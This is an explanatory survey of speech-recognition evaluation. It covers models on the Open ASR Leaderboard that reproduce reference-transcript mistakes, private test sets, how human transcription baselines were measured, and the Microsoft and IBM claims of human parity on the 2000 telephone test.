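Further training doesn't always narrow a model in this way. Gündüz trained two recognisers, Whisper and MMS, on the same 12.5 hours of volunteer-recorded Kazakh speech and tested them on five other kinds of speech from the same collection. Whisper's error rate rose by 2.2 points, while MMS's fell by 3.5. Gündüz suspects that Whisper's text-generating decoder, which MMS lacks, adapted too closely to the wording of the training data, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure. Broader data also helped with Turkish. Gündüz trained a model on a more varied 875 hours of speech and averaged several saved versions of it. The resulting model matched large-v3 on FLEURS, with an error rate of 8.16%.

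None of this broke a rule, and the tuned model may be the right choice for a customer who transcribes Turkish news. But its first place is not evidence that it recognises Turkish better in general.

### Copying the transcribers' habits

The Russian experiment with Whisper showed that a model can lower its error rate by learning how a collection's transcribers write. Hume AI, a company that sells voice products, looked for the same effect in 11 open models from the Open ASR Leaderboard. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) reported early results in July, and *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) presented the full study in August. The study's three tests all use places where the recording gives a model no good reason to write what is in the reference transcript.

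The most informative test uses mistakes in the references. In VoxPopuli, for example, one reference omits the "Thank you" at the start of a European Parliament speech, and six of the 11 models omitted it too. To find such mistakes in bulk, the researchers ran four recognisers and flagged every place where all four outputs matched but differed from the reference. They found 1,113 probable errors in 745 clips, affecting 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. Human corrections included 93% of the flagged errors.

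The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes. The other five, with error rates of 6.5% or more, reproduced at most 9%. Four of those five were on the panel that flagged the mistakes, which could have favoured them, though the researchers scored each one only against the other three. The fifth, Whisper, was not on the panel and reproduced the smallest share of the mistakes. Scoring against the human corrections left the order of the models almost unchanged.

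A model might also repeat a mistake because the passage is hard, so the researchers changed the sound around the passage. The table shows how often each model reproduced the references' mistakes on the original clips, on the same clips with eight seconds of ordinary conversation added at the end, and on parliamentary speeches from June 2026, which were given after all the models had finished training.

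| Model | Original clips | Conversation added | New speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite Speech | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

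Adding unrelated speech to the end of a clip removed most of the effect in five of the six models, even though it doesn't make the earlier words any clearer. Adding another VoxPopuli clip instead left the effect in place. These models apparently transcribe audio differently when it sounds like the benchmark. On the new speeches, the gap between the top six models' average and that of the other five shrank from about 17 points to 4. The new reference transcripts contain different mistakes, so the gap between models is more informative than the change in any single model's score.

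The correct words were sometimes still available inside the model. Phi-4 always left out the opening thanks when it transcribed a set of such clips, but included them 61% of the time when the researchers asked for a Spanish translation. In three other models, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that VoxPopuli audio produced and removed it from one layer. The models then followed the recording in about nine out of ten places where they had previously copied a mistake.

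For the second test, the researchers silenced a number in each recording and checked whether the model still wrote it. In one clip, a model wrote "2011" before "draft budget" even though the year had been silenced. Some of the top models recovered 30% to 40% of the missing numbers on LibriSpeech. Guessing from context can explain part of this, so the comparison with new recordings matters more. Cohere's model recovered 18.5% of the numbers on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on the new speeches, but most of the other models showed little difference. The evidence from this test is therefore weaker, and it is strongest for one or two models.

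The third test uses spelling. Some LibriSpeech references have "anyone" and others the older "any one", which sound the same. The researchers measured how often a model matched the reference for each form and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always writes "anyone" scores 0%, one that chooses at random about 50%, and one that always matches the reference 100%. Eight of the 11 models scored above 50%. On a similar test, with "Mr" in VoxPopuli and "Mister" in LibriSpeech, six were significantly above 50% and some reached about 90%. Part of this may be harmless, since old-fashioned wording is a fair clue to old-fashioned spelling.

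These habits can noticeably affect a leaderboard. The top six models reproduced about 17 percentage points more of the mistakes than the others did. Since the mistakes affect 3% of the words, a rough calculation suggests the extra copying lowered the top models' word error rate by half a point. The two groups were at least 0.7 points apart. Lebryk and colleagues also point out that a model can't score below about 3% on the original VoxPopuli references without copying some of their errors, so an extremely low score there would be a warning sign.

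They don't know how the models learned the habits. In the commonly used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the affected models copied mistakes slightly less often for those speakers (22%) than for the rest (26%). Most of the affected models had trained on less than a million hours of speech, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR, so a small benchmark may have made up a larger share of their training data. The test data may also have leaked, or developers may have repeatedly selected models by their test scores.

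Hume stands to benefit from these findings, because its July report used them to argue for withheld test data, which its new benchmark provides. However, none of the 11 models is Hume's, and Hume published the scripts so that others can repeat the tests. Eric Bezzam of Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, co-wrote the summary in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* with Lebryk and Baird. The leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab that reports the results of the reference-error and spelling tests for all its models.

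### The private test sets

Hugging Face added private recordings to the leaderboard in May 2026. Two data vendors, Appen and DataoceanAI, supplied 11 sets with about 30 hours of English, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). Six sets contain scripted speech and five contain conversation, and the speakers have American, British, Australian, Canadian or Indian accents. Developers submit a model with its results on the public sets, and Hugging Face checks those results and tests the model on the private sets. It publishes five averages, including one for all scripted sets, but no scores for individual sets, so that developers can't target one vendor or accent.

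The default ranking still uses only the public sets, and readers have to switch the private ones on. In an example from Appen (2026), including the private sets moved a model from Zoom up three places to first and the public leader down one. On the private sets alone, the best average error rate was 8.46%, while the public leader's average on the public sets was 5.33%. The sets contain different speech, so the gap doesn't measure how far models have fitted the public tests. The changes in rank are more useful evidence of that, though they could also come from real differences in what the models are good at.

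For the private half of its index, Artificial Analysis had participants use their own phones and computers to record themselves reading the kind of prompts people give voice agents. The company chose 469 clips, totaling about 250 minutes, from around 1,300 recordings and checked every transcript by hand. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest error rate on this set, 1.6%. The prompts are new, but participants read them aloud, so the set provides little evidence of how well models transcribe conversation.

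*FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a leaderboard that tests speech recorded at a distance. The organisers recorded 15 new speakers and never release the test audio. Developers submit their models, which the organisers run on their own computers. The organisers refuse commercial services that only work over the internet, because scoring them would mean sending the recordings to the company being tested. This protects the test but excludes many of the systems people buy. By contrast, Hugging Face's private ranking includes models from AssemblyAI and Zoom, and ElevenLabs leads Artificial Analysis's index, so those companies have presumably received the audio, though not the transcripts.

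### Objections to the private sets

In a comment on Hugging Face's announcement, the researcher Wei Chu wrote that both vendors also sell training data to companies that build speech recognisers. Hugging Face has asked the vendors not to supply these recordings to clients, but concedes that similar data from them could still help. The Turkish case suggests the effect could be large, since similar data there made a difference of about three points on one test, while only 0.05 points separated the top two models on the public leaderboard in March 2026. Hugging Face expects that using two vendors will balance out the advantage each one gives its clients, but a developer who buys from both would keep that advantage.

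Comparing a model's average on each vendor's sets would be a useful check. Hugging Face doesn't publish those averages, but its definitions seem to allow anyone to work them out. Let M be the overall average, which weights the vendors equally, and let S and C be the averages over the six scripted and five conversational sets. If these are plain averages, a model's average on Appen's seven sets is

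(6S + 5C − 8M) / 3

and its average on DataoceanAI's four sets is 2M minus that result. The same sum would tell a developer which vendor's data to buy. Organisers who hide detailed scores should check whether the published averages give them away.

Keeping a test set private also makes its errors harder to find. Researchers could find the mistakes in VoxPopuli because its recordings and references are public, but a private set could have just as many without anyone outside noticing. Hugging Face says it built tools to catch mismatched transcripts, and Artificial Analysis describes its manual review, but readers can't check either account. Gündüz had the same problem with the Turkish leaderboard. Its maintainer hasn't published what the private set contains, is the only person who can score models on it, and did not score the improved ones. Gündüz therefore treated the private result as a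 warning and based the argument on tests that others can repeat.

The organiser also has to apply the same rules to everyone, which Chatbot Arena failed to do when it let a few companies test many models privately. Even an honest organiser reveals a little about the private test with every score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition for AI systems, whose organisers warned of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

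Hugging Face's caution limits the damage a flawed private set could do, but a developer can still reach the top of the default ranking by fitting a model to the public tests. Artificial Analysis gives developers less reason to do that, but half of its index depends on data that only one company can check. Publishing each private set once a replacement is ready would let outsiders find its errors and recalculate the old scores, though the organiser would have to keep paying for new recordings.

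## Measuring how well people do

Leaderboards rank systems against one another. Comparing a system with people requires a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test under a stated procedure. To measure it, researchers have people transcribe the same recordings and score their transcripts in the same way as the system's. The procedure can affect the score more than the choice of transcribers does. Two companies measured professional transcribers on the CallHome test within about a year of each other, and one found an error rate of 11.3% while the other found 6.8%.

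### Lippmann's comparisons

In 1997 Lippmann collected the available human results for six kinds of test material, from single digits to telephone calls. The studies differed in almost every respect.

| Material | Who listened | Procedure | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, alone and in strings | 3 listeners | heard only the 70 hardest recordings | 0.009% of recordings |
| Naval database queries | 1 listener | 300 sentences | 0.1% |
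| Newspaper sentences with car noise | 12 college-educated adults | free replay, spelling corrected, average score | about 1% |
| Newspaper sentences, US and British readers | 20 native speakers | replay allowed, spelling corrected | 2.6% |
| The same sentences | 10 Dutch speakers | the same | 7.4% |
| Business news, four microphones | 15 listeners | spelling of names corrected, average score | 1.9% |
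| The same recordings | the same listeners | majority vote of three | 0.5% |
| Switchboard calls | court reporters and temporary staff | ordinary transcription work | 4% |

The digit result came from the most elaborate procedure. Twenty-six listeners first heard artificially degraded versions of the recordings. They could replay anything, earned bonus pay for making fewer mistakes, and got 0.105% of the recordings wrong. Three listeners then heard the original versions of the 70 recordings that someone had gotten wrong, and made two or three errors each. Dividing those errors by the whole collection of more than 25,000 recordings gives 0.009%, assuming the three would have made no errors on the recordings they didn't hear. That is a fair estimate of what human hearing can achieve, though a tired listener typing out all 25,000 would surely do worse.

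The experimenters also corrected people's spelling, changing "Fanny May" to "Fannie Mae" and "Sheerson Leeman" to "Shearson Lehman", which sometimes halved the human error rate. They did this because a recogniser of the time chose words from a fixed list and could not misspell a name on it. But the corrections also give people credit for names they may never have heard of.

Pooling the listeners' answers made the largest difference. On the business news recordings, a majority vote of three listeners cut the error rate from 1.9% to 0.5%. If their mistakes had been independent, at least two of the three would have got the same word wrong only about 0.1% of the time (3 × 0.019²). Some words were therefore hard for everybody, and the vote mainly removed lapses of attention. A vote had also halved the error rate in the car noise study, but Lippmann reported the average for that study and the vote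 for business news. He argued that the business news material was harder, so the vote better represented what highly motivated listeners could achieve. Using the vote instead of the average makes the ratio of machine to human error nearly four times as large.

Lippmann acknowledged that repeated listening, voting and spelling correction sometimes inflated human performance, and that he always reported the lowest error rate he could find for both people and machines. These choices don't change his main conclusion, because machines then made about ten times as many errors as people on most of the material. When human and machine error rates are within a percentage point of each other, the choice of procedure can determine which is lower.

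### Where the 4% figure came from

For two decades, researchers quoted 4% as the human error rate on conversational telephone speech. The figure comes from the Switchboard row of Lippmann's comparison and is the average error rate of the original transcripts, which court reporters and temporary employees had typed. Linguists and speech scientists checked more than 14,000 words of these transcripts. They listened repeatedly to both sides of each call, examined the waveform and voted on passages that were faint, fast or partly covered by the other speaker. Lippmann's source for the figure was a 1996 personal communication from A. Martin.

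The 4% described people producing transcripts in bulk, but later users treated it as a property of human hearing. IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011), a presentation by an American intelligence research agency, charts two decades of speech tests and marks a band between 2% and 4% as the "Range of Human Error In Transcription". The chart uses the same band for read sentences, news broadcasts and telephone conversations, although Lippmann's own figures for human error differ several-fold between read and spontaneous speech.

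Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, called the source of the number "ephemeral" and made their own measurement at Microsoft. Stolcke and Droppo complained that the personal communication came without further data. This is a little unfair to Lippmann, who described how the experts checked the words. But nobody can re-examine the transcripts, find out how many typists made them or see how much the typists differed. The calls also differed from those in the 2000 test, which researchers were by then using to compare people with machines.

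There is better evidence that 4% was about right for what it measured. In *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*, Zayats, Tran and colleagues (2019) compared an early release of the Switchboard transcripts with Mississippi State University's careful revision. Across 1.3 million words, the two differed by 5%, not counting some differences that came only from the transcription rules. The revisers had put the original error rate at about 10%. Zayats and colleagues suggest that their figure is lower because they ignored those differences in rules and because their early release already contained some corrections.

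### How much careful transcribers disagree

The Linguistic Data Consortium had a practical reason to measure human error. In the early 2000s it supplied reference transcripts for EARS, a DARPA programme to make speech recognition much more accurate, and those transcripts had to contain fewer errors than the output of the systems being tested. *Linguistic Resources for Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text* (Strassel, 2004) describes the consortium's two transcription methods. For careful transcription, an annotator marks the speakers' turns by hand and writes out every word. A second pass checks the whole transcript and revisits difficult sections, and senior transcribers then review it. This takes at least 40 hours for each hour of speech. For quick transcription, software marks the turns and the annotator makes a single pass, with a target of five hours for each hour of speech.

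The consortium transcribed 36 calls from NIST's 2003 test twice by the careful method. *What is Quality?* (Cieri, 2006) reports that the two versions differed by 4.1% when one was used as the reference and 4.5% when the other was. The figures probably differ because NIST's rules penalise an extra "um" but not a missing one. Scored against the same two versions, the consortium's quick transcripts had error rates of 6.5% and 6.2%, and those from a commercial service, WordWave, had 6.3% and 6.6%. The commercial service would therefore have missed the 5.6% target that EARS set for its machines in 2007. Cieri concluded that human transcription needed to improve.

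These figures measure disagreement, and Cieri warns that agreement is not the same as accuracy. If two transcribers each get a different 2% of the words wrong, their transcripts will disagree on about 4%. If they make the same mistake, perhaps because the same supervisor trained them, it won't appear in the figure. Any human baseline has this problem because the reference is also a human transcript, so the measured rate includes errors in the reference as well as the listener's own.

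The same reasoning may explain a discrepancy with a later study. Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010), in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*, compared the two methods across three languages and found that careful transcription produced more agreement. Zayats and colleagues give the study's figure for quick transcription of English calls as 9.6% disagreement, far above Cieri's 6.2% to 6.5%. The higher figure probably compares quick transcripts with each other, and the lower one compares them with careful ones. Suppose a careful transcript has about 2.15% of its words wrong, half of the average disagreement between two careful transcripts. A quick transcript that differs from it by 6.35% would then have about 4.2% wrong, and two quick ones would disagree on about 8.4%, which is not far from 9.6%.

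Zayats and colleagues report that 95% of the disagreement between careful transcribers came from judgement calls with no right answer, involving contractions, fast or unclear speech, and places where speakers hesitated or restarted. Leaving out hesitations and broken-off words lowered Cieri's error rate by 1.5 points, and scoring against five independent transcripts instead of one lowered it by 2.3 points. News broadcasts have fewer passages that require such judgements, and two transcripts of the same programmes differed by only 1.3%, or 0.9% with a newer NIST mapping file.

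Cieri proposed that transcribers write out the clear passages in full and mark the unclear ones for scorers to ignore. This would save much of the labour spent on passages that never get a settled answer. It would also make the test easier, and transcribers would have to mark the unclear passages before anyone saw the scores, so that an organiser couldn't call a passage unclear because a favoured system had got it wrong.

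### Two protocols for one test

Microsoft and IBM both had professionals transcribe the 2000 telephone test, but for different purposes. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft wanted the error rate of a trained professional doing normal work. Microsoft already sent recordings to a large transcription vendor every week, and one week it included the test without comment. IBM arranged the work specially with Appen, which later supplied private recordings for the Open ASR Leaderboard. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* describes IBM's procedure, and Stolcke and Droppo add some details they learned from its authors.

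| Choice | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers | the vendor's usual staff | three native speakers chosen for their past work |
| Awareness | no special instructions | the vendor knew about the experiment and took part |
| Rules | the vendor's usual ones | the consortium's guidelines for the reference transcripts |
| Sound | short segments from one side of the call | the whole conversation |
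| First pass | one transcriber | 3 or 4 listens, 12 to 14 hours per hour of speech |
| Check | a second listener corrected errors | a senior transcriber, 1 or 2 more listens, up to 2 hours per hour |
| Score reported | the one finished transcript | the best of the three |
| Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| CallHome | 11.3% | 6.8% |

IBM made the more thorough attempt to find the limit of human accuracy, and Stolcke and Droppo think it may have come close to the agreement between the consortium's careful transcribers. They have no doubt that people could do better. The transcript behind IBM's published figures took four to six listening passes, and the 12 to 18 that Stolcke and Droppo count is the total for all three transcripts in the experiment. IBM's method took at most about 16 hours for each hour of speech, compared with 40 or more for the consortium's careful transcripts. More transcribers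 could have taken part, and they could have discussed their disagreements. Stolcke and Droppo ask where to draw the line on human effort, which depends on the claim being made. Someone deciding whether to replace a transcription service needs to know how that service performs in an ordinary week, while testing a claim that no person could do better requires something closer to the consortium's method, with a vote among the transcribers.

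It is harder to decide how much of a call the transcribers should hear. Microsoft gave people the same segments as its recogniser, whose language model carried nothing over from one segment to the next. That fairly tests whether people or the recogniser make better use of the same input, but Stolcke and Droppo acknowledge that it also took away an advantage people normally have. IBM's listeners could get used to a speaker's voice and pick up names and topics as the call went on. A baseline without that context underestimates how well people transcribe calls in practice.

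IBM's use of the reference guidelines gave its transcribers some help, since a transcriber who knows how the references treat contractions and broken-off words will match them more often without hearing any better. But people who had never seen the rules would have been at a disadvantage, because the recognisers had learned from thousands of transcripts, many of them written in a similar style. Microsoft's researchers dealt with the same problem by adjusting the text of the finished human transcripts by trial and error until systematic differences from the references were gone, which Stolcke and Droppo admit was in effect "cheating" on the transcribers' behalf.

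Such adjustments are hard to repeat. Mansfield and colleagues could not reproduce Microsoft's human error rate on Switchboard. They also got a different rate on CallHome, 14.0% compared with Microsoft's published 11.3%. As on Switchboard, part of the gap may come from averaging over speakers instead of words.

### Missing words on CallHome

The two companies' results differ by 0.8 points on Switchboard and by 4.5 on CallHome. IBM's researchers had expected a much higher error rate on CallHome than they measured. When they compared the most common errors, they found that their best transcriber had left out far fewer words than Microsoft's.

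The published lists of omitted words show roughly how large the effect is. On CallHome, the ten words that Microsoft's transcribers omitted most often account for 444 errors, compared with 135 for the ten most common omissions in IBM's best transcript. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcript omits them 20 and 18 times. The difference of 309 errors equals 1.4 percentage points of error rate on this 21,600-word test. On Switchboard, the totals are 223 and 134, a difference of 0.4 points. These lists alone explain about a third of the gap in error rate on CallHome and half of the gap on Switchboard.

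Stolcke and Droppo suggest that hearing the whole conversation helped IBM's transcribers with CallHome, where relatives talk about people and events outsiders don't know. Older experiments in Lippmann's review show how much context can matter. In one, listeners heard stretches cut from secretly recorded conversations about college life. They got about 45% of words wrong when a stretch lasted 0.3 seconds, 15% at one second and 5% at two. Accuracy improved fastest in the first two seconds, though, and many of Microsoft's segments must have been at least that long.

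IBM's guidelines and slower pace probably mattered at least as much as the extra context, judging by the words that transcribers left out. People rarely need to know the topic of a call to hear "I" or "and". They leave such words out because they are working quickly, or because nobody has told them to transcribe every word. Mansfield and colleagues found that Microsoft's transcribers were more likely to miss a word than to mishear it, and suggest that the transcribers may have saved effort by skipping unclear speech. The transcribers missed over 13% of conversational words such as "uh-huh" and "um" on CallHome, compared with 8% on Switchboard.

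Nobody has separated the two. An experimenter could give one group of transcribers whole calls and another group isolated segments, with the same instructions and the same time for both. The groups would then swap conditions for a second set of calls, to cancel out any difference in skill between them.

Context didn't prevent every error. One CallHome conversation mentions someone called Bentsy. Microsoft's transcribers wrote "Bensi" seven times, and IBM's best transcriber, who could listen to the whole call, wrote "Benji" ten times. Under the rules of some older studies in Lippmann's review, an experimenter might have corrected "Bensi" as a spelling mistake.

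### The best of three transcribers

IBM published the scores of all three transcribers, before and after the senior transcriber checked their work. The averages below are calculated from those scores.

| Transcriber | Switchboard, unchecked | Switchboard, checked | CallHome, unchecked | CallHome, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
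| Average | 5.7% | 5.3% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| Microsoft's vendor | not reported | 5.9% | not reported | 11.3% |

The widely quoted figures, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, come from the second transcriber, whom IBM selected by score on the test itself. Picking the best of several people this way makes the result partly luck, just as it does when developers pick the best of several systems. Luck probably played a small part here, because the second transcriber had the lowest error rate on both tests, with and without checking. Anyone choosing by the Switchboard scores alone would have picked the same person, and the selection would then not have biased the CallHome figure.

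Even so, the number is the error rate of the best of three transcribers, all of whom IBM and its vendor had already chosen for their good work. The group's average was 0.2 points higher on Switchboard and 0.6 higher on CallHome. The check had a similar effect, lowering the average by 0.4 points on Switchboard and 0.5 on CallHome. Its effect on individual scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 points and was smallest for the best transcriber.

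Three people are also too few to estimate the average precisely. If we treat them as a sample of similar professionals, a 95% interval for the average checked score runs from about 4.6% to 6.0% on Switchboard and from 6.1% to 8.7% on CallHome. (With three scores, such an interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average.) Microsoft's 5.9% on Switchboard falls just inside the first interval, so the disagreement there may be due only to who happened to do the work. Its 11.3% on CallHome is far outside the second, so the procedures must have made a difference there.

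That calculation covers only the uncertainty from the choice of transcriber. The choice of callers adds more, especially on CallHome, where the human error rates Microsoft measured had a standard deviation of 7.0 points across speakers, compared with 3.4 on Switchboard. This limits how well either company's figure represents family phone calls in general, but it doesn't help explain the gap between the two figures, since both companies used the same calls.

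### A procedure for a human baseline

An evaluator can avoid most of these disputes by settling five things before anyone starts to transcribe.

1. **Name the population.** "Human performance" could mean a vendor's usual staff, hand-picked experts or adults off the street. Dutch listeners made nearly three times as many errors as native speakers on the same English sentences, and NIST's *ASR Metrics* gives a word error rate of 10.3% for the human-made closed captions in one news collection. If the claim is about experts, choose them by their scores on other recordings.

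2. **Fix the effort.** Decide how often people may listen, how long they may take, whether someone checks their work and whether they vote. Write down the pay as well, since a bonus for accuracy changes how people work. It is best to score the transcripts at more than one stage, as IBM did before and after checking, because readers can then see what the extra work bought. IBM's whole exercise covered 3.7 hours of speech and, at the rates it gave, would have taken 150 to 180 hours of work.

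3. **Match the conditions.** Give people and machines the same sound, the same transcription rules and the same clean-up, with the clean-up rules written before any scoring. If people hear the whole conversation and the machine doesn't, say so, and test a second group of people on the machine's segments. A recogniser that combines the output of several models, as Microsoft's did, should also face a pooled human transcript.

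4. **Report the spread.** Publish every transcriber's score and the average, and give the best score only alongside them. Show how the error rate varies between speakers too. Where two careful people often disagree, have several of them transcribe a sample independently, so that readers know how much of the measured error comes from the reference.

5. **Publish the transcripts.** Microsoft submitted its human transcripts to the Linguistic Data Consortium for publication and provided them to Mansfield's team, so other researchers could rescore them and discover that people mostly miss words. Nobody could do that for the 4% figure. If the test set is still sealed, the transcripts would give away the answers, and the evaluator should hold them back until the test retires.

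## Judging an announcement of human parity

A claim of human parity means that a system's score equals or beats a human baseline. Microsoft first made this claim for telephone conversations in October 2016. IBM disputed it the following March, and Microsoft repeated it in August 2017. Both companies used NIST's 2000 telephone test, so they were arguing mostly about how well people do on it.

| Date | Company | Switchboard, machine | CallHome, machine | Human baseline | Claim |
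|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% | 5.9% and 11.3% | parity |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% | 5.1% and 6.8% | no parity yet |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | not reported | 5.1% | parity on Switchboard |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.1% and 6.8% | near the limit of the test |

### What the companies wrote

Microsoft's researchers posted their paper on 17 October 2016. In the abstract, quoted in BigDataWire's *Microsoft Claims Speech Recognition ‘Parity’* (2016), they called the result "the first time that human parity has been reported for conversational speech". The machine's error rates in that version were 5.9% and 11.1%, and a revision lowered them to 5.8% and 11.0%. The later journal version, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues' *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, kept the revised error rates but made a more cautious claim. It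 replaced "Achieving" in the title with "Toward" and described the human figure as a rate "for commercial bulk transcription". It concluded that recognisers were "approximating human parity", given enough training data that matched the test.

The company's announcement was much broader. Microsoft wrote that its technology recognised the words in a conversation "as well as a person does", and quoted its chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, saying "We've reached human parity". The company gave the Switchboard figure but didn't mention CallHome, where both the machine and the people made nearly twice as many errors. It also said readers could expect the same error rate from a person hearing the same conversation, although the transcribers had heard only short, separate segments. Further down, Microsoft cautioned that parity did not mean perfection, and near the end it listed the work that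 remained, including recognising speech at noisy parties, in cars on the highway, when several people are talking, and from speakers of every age and accent.

The headlines left out most of those limits. The Next Web ran *Microsoft’s speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016), and SiliconANGLE ran *Microsoft says its speech recognition AI is a match for any human* (2016), which opened by suggesting that the news could be the "death knell for stenographers everywhere". Someone who read only the headlines would not have known that the human benchmark was a transcription vendor's regular weekly work.

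In March 2017 IBM (2017) announced a record word error rate of 5.5% on Switchboard and put human parity at 5.1%, which no system had reached. Neowin's *IBM beats Microsoft's word error rate in speech recognition, achieves 5.5%* quoted the company as "not popping the champagne yet". IBM had an obvious interest in raising the standard that its rival Microsoft had just met, but its own system also fell short of the new one. IBM's press release, too, left out CallHome, although its researchers had written in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* that parity there was "a distant dream".

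Microsoft accepted the 5.1% figure and announced in August that it had matched it. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports results only on Switchboard and leaves CallHome to future work. The second claim therefore covered half as much of the test as the first. In its announcement, Microsoft named the Switchboard task throughout and said that noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data were still unsolved. The press again went further. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s speech recognition systems achieve parity with humans* (2017) said the company's systems could now recognise spoken words "just as well as humans can".

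A small final change lowered the error rate of Microsoft's recogniser on the Switchboard test from 5.2% to 5.1%, while the rate on the development set stayed at 7.2%. The researchers had noticed that the recogniser often wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker said "uh", so they added a penalty for writing "uh-huh" and similar words. They correctly used the development set to choose the size of the penalty, but they got the idea from studying errors on the test itself. Although the fix is sensible and affects only about 20 words, it is a mild case of test-set reuse. Without it, the recogniser would not have matched the human figure.

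### Which people?

In the 2016 comparison, the machine matched the usual staff of Microsoft's transcription vendor on both halves of the test, Switchboard and CallHome. IBM's best transcriber had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. The same machine's error rate was 0.7 percentage points higher than this transcriber's on Switchboard, and it made 62% more errors on CallHome. Using the average of IBM's three transcribers, 5.3% and 7.4%, hardly changes this.

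On Switchboard, whether a system reached human parity depends on which transcribers it is compared with. Microsoft's 2016 system made fewer errors than the company's transcription vendor but more than IBM's transcribers. Its 2017 system matched the best of IBM's transcribers and beat their average. On CallHome, both companies' systems beat Microsoft's vendor, but IBM's best transcriber was far more accurate than either system.

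Neither baseline is the wrong one, but a comparison with a vendor's ordinary work doesn't support "a match for any human".

The choice of people matters even more for accents. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, a critique of such claims, compares human transcribers with Baidu's Deep Speech 2 recogniser on several kinds of speech. The transcribers did worse on non-American accents, and the critique suggests that this was because most of them were American. A machine that beat them on Indian English might still do worse than Indian transcribers, who are used to the accent.

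### Which speech?

The "conversational speech" in the title of Microsoft's paper was English telephone calls between native speakers in the United States. Mansfield and colleagues point out that the recordings are not noisy and don't represent the current US population. Microsoft trained its recogniser on about 2,000 hours of similar calls, including other calls by most of the speakers in the Switchboard test.

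CallHome is a partial check on this, because little of the training data resembles calls between relatives. The machine's error rate rose from 5.8% on Switchboard to 11.0% on CallHome. The rate for Microsoft's transcribers rose about as much, from 5.9% to 11.3%, so the machine seems to handle casual talk as well as they do. But the rate for IBM's best transcriber rose only from 5.1% to 6.8%, so the machine was much worse than that transcriber at moving from one kind of call to another.

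Microsoft's own project page, *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, describes parity as "a moving target" as the task grows to include harder speech. Its first example is conversation between people who know each other, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper's claim of parity on phone calls of exactly that kind.

### Is the gap larger than the noise?

In 2016 the machine led by 0.1 percentage points on Switchboard, about 20 words out of 21,400, and by 0.3 points on CallHome, about 65 words. Stolcke and Droppo ran three standard significance tests, including the matched-pairs test, and found no significant difference between the machine and the people.

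This is weaker support for parity than it sounds, because a small test can miss a large difference. To show that two error rates are practically equal, a tester should decide beforehand how small a difference would not matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. On Switchboard, the spread across speakers gives the difference a standard error of 0.42 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7 points worse than the human transcribers to 0.9 points better, so Microsoft could have claimed parity to within one point. On CallHome, the standard error is about 0.7 points even after excluding two people who spoke only briefly on someone else's line, so the margin would have to be nearly two points.

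IBM's denial of parity has the same weakness on Switchboard. Its machine was 0.4 points behind its best transcriber, which is about one standard error if their error rates varied across speakers as Microsoft's did. The gap on CallHome was 3.5 points, or about five standard errors. IBM could have made a much stronger case by leading with CallHome.

How the text is cleaned can also change the result of a significance test. Mansfield's team scored the same machine and human transcripts with its own scripts. Two of the tests again found no significant difference, but a sign test, which counts the utterances on which each side did better, now favoured the machine.

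### Were both scored alike?

Microsoft gave human transcribers and its speech recognition system the same segments, and NIST's program scored both against the same reference transcripts. The researchers cleaned up the human transcripts by trial and error, which lowered the human error rate. This made parity harder for the system to reach, so the clean-up counts in favour of Microsoft's claim.

The machine had a different kind of advantage, because its developers had tuned it to the scoring rule. Word error rate counts a missing word and a wrong word as one error each, so anyone who is sure a word was spoken but can't make it out should guess. Professional transcribers have good reason not to, because a customer may prefer a gap to an invented word. Microsoft's vendor left out 6.5% of the words on CallHome. If the transcribers had guessed at all of them and been right a quarter of the time,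 their error rate would have been about 9.7% instead of 11.3%, below the machine's 11.0%. The one-in-four success rate is made up, but it shows that a modest change in instructions could have reversed the result.

The August 2017 system also received more information than its predecessor, because its language model used what both speakers had said earlier in the conversation to predict the next words. IBM's transcribers had heard whole conversations, so comparing the system's 5.1% error rate with their 5.1% is fair in this respect. Comparing it with the 5.9% error rate of Microsoft's own transcribers would not be fair, because they heard each segment separately.

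### Are the errors of the same kind?

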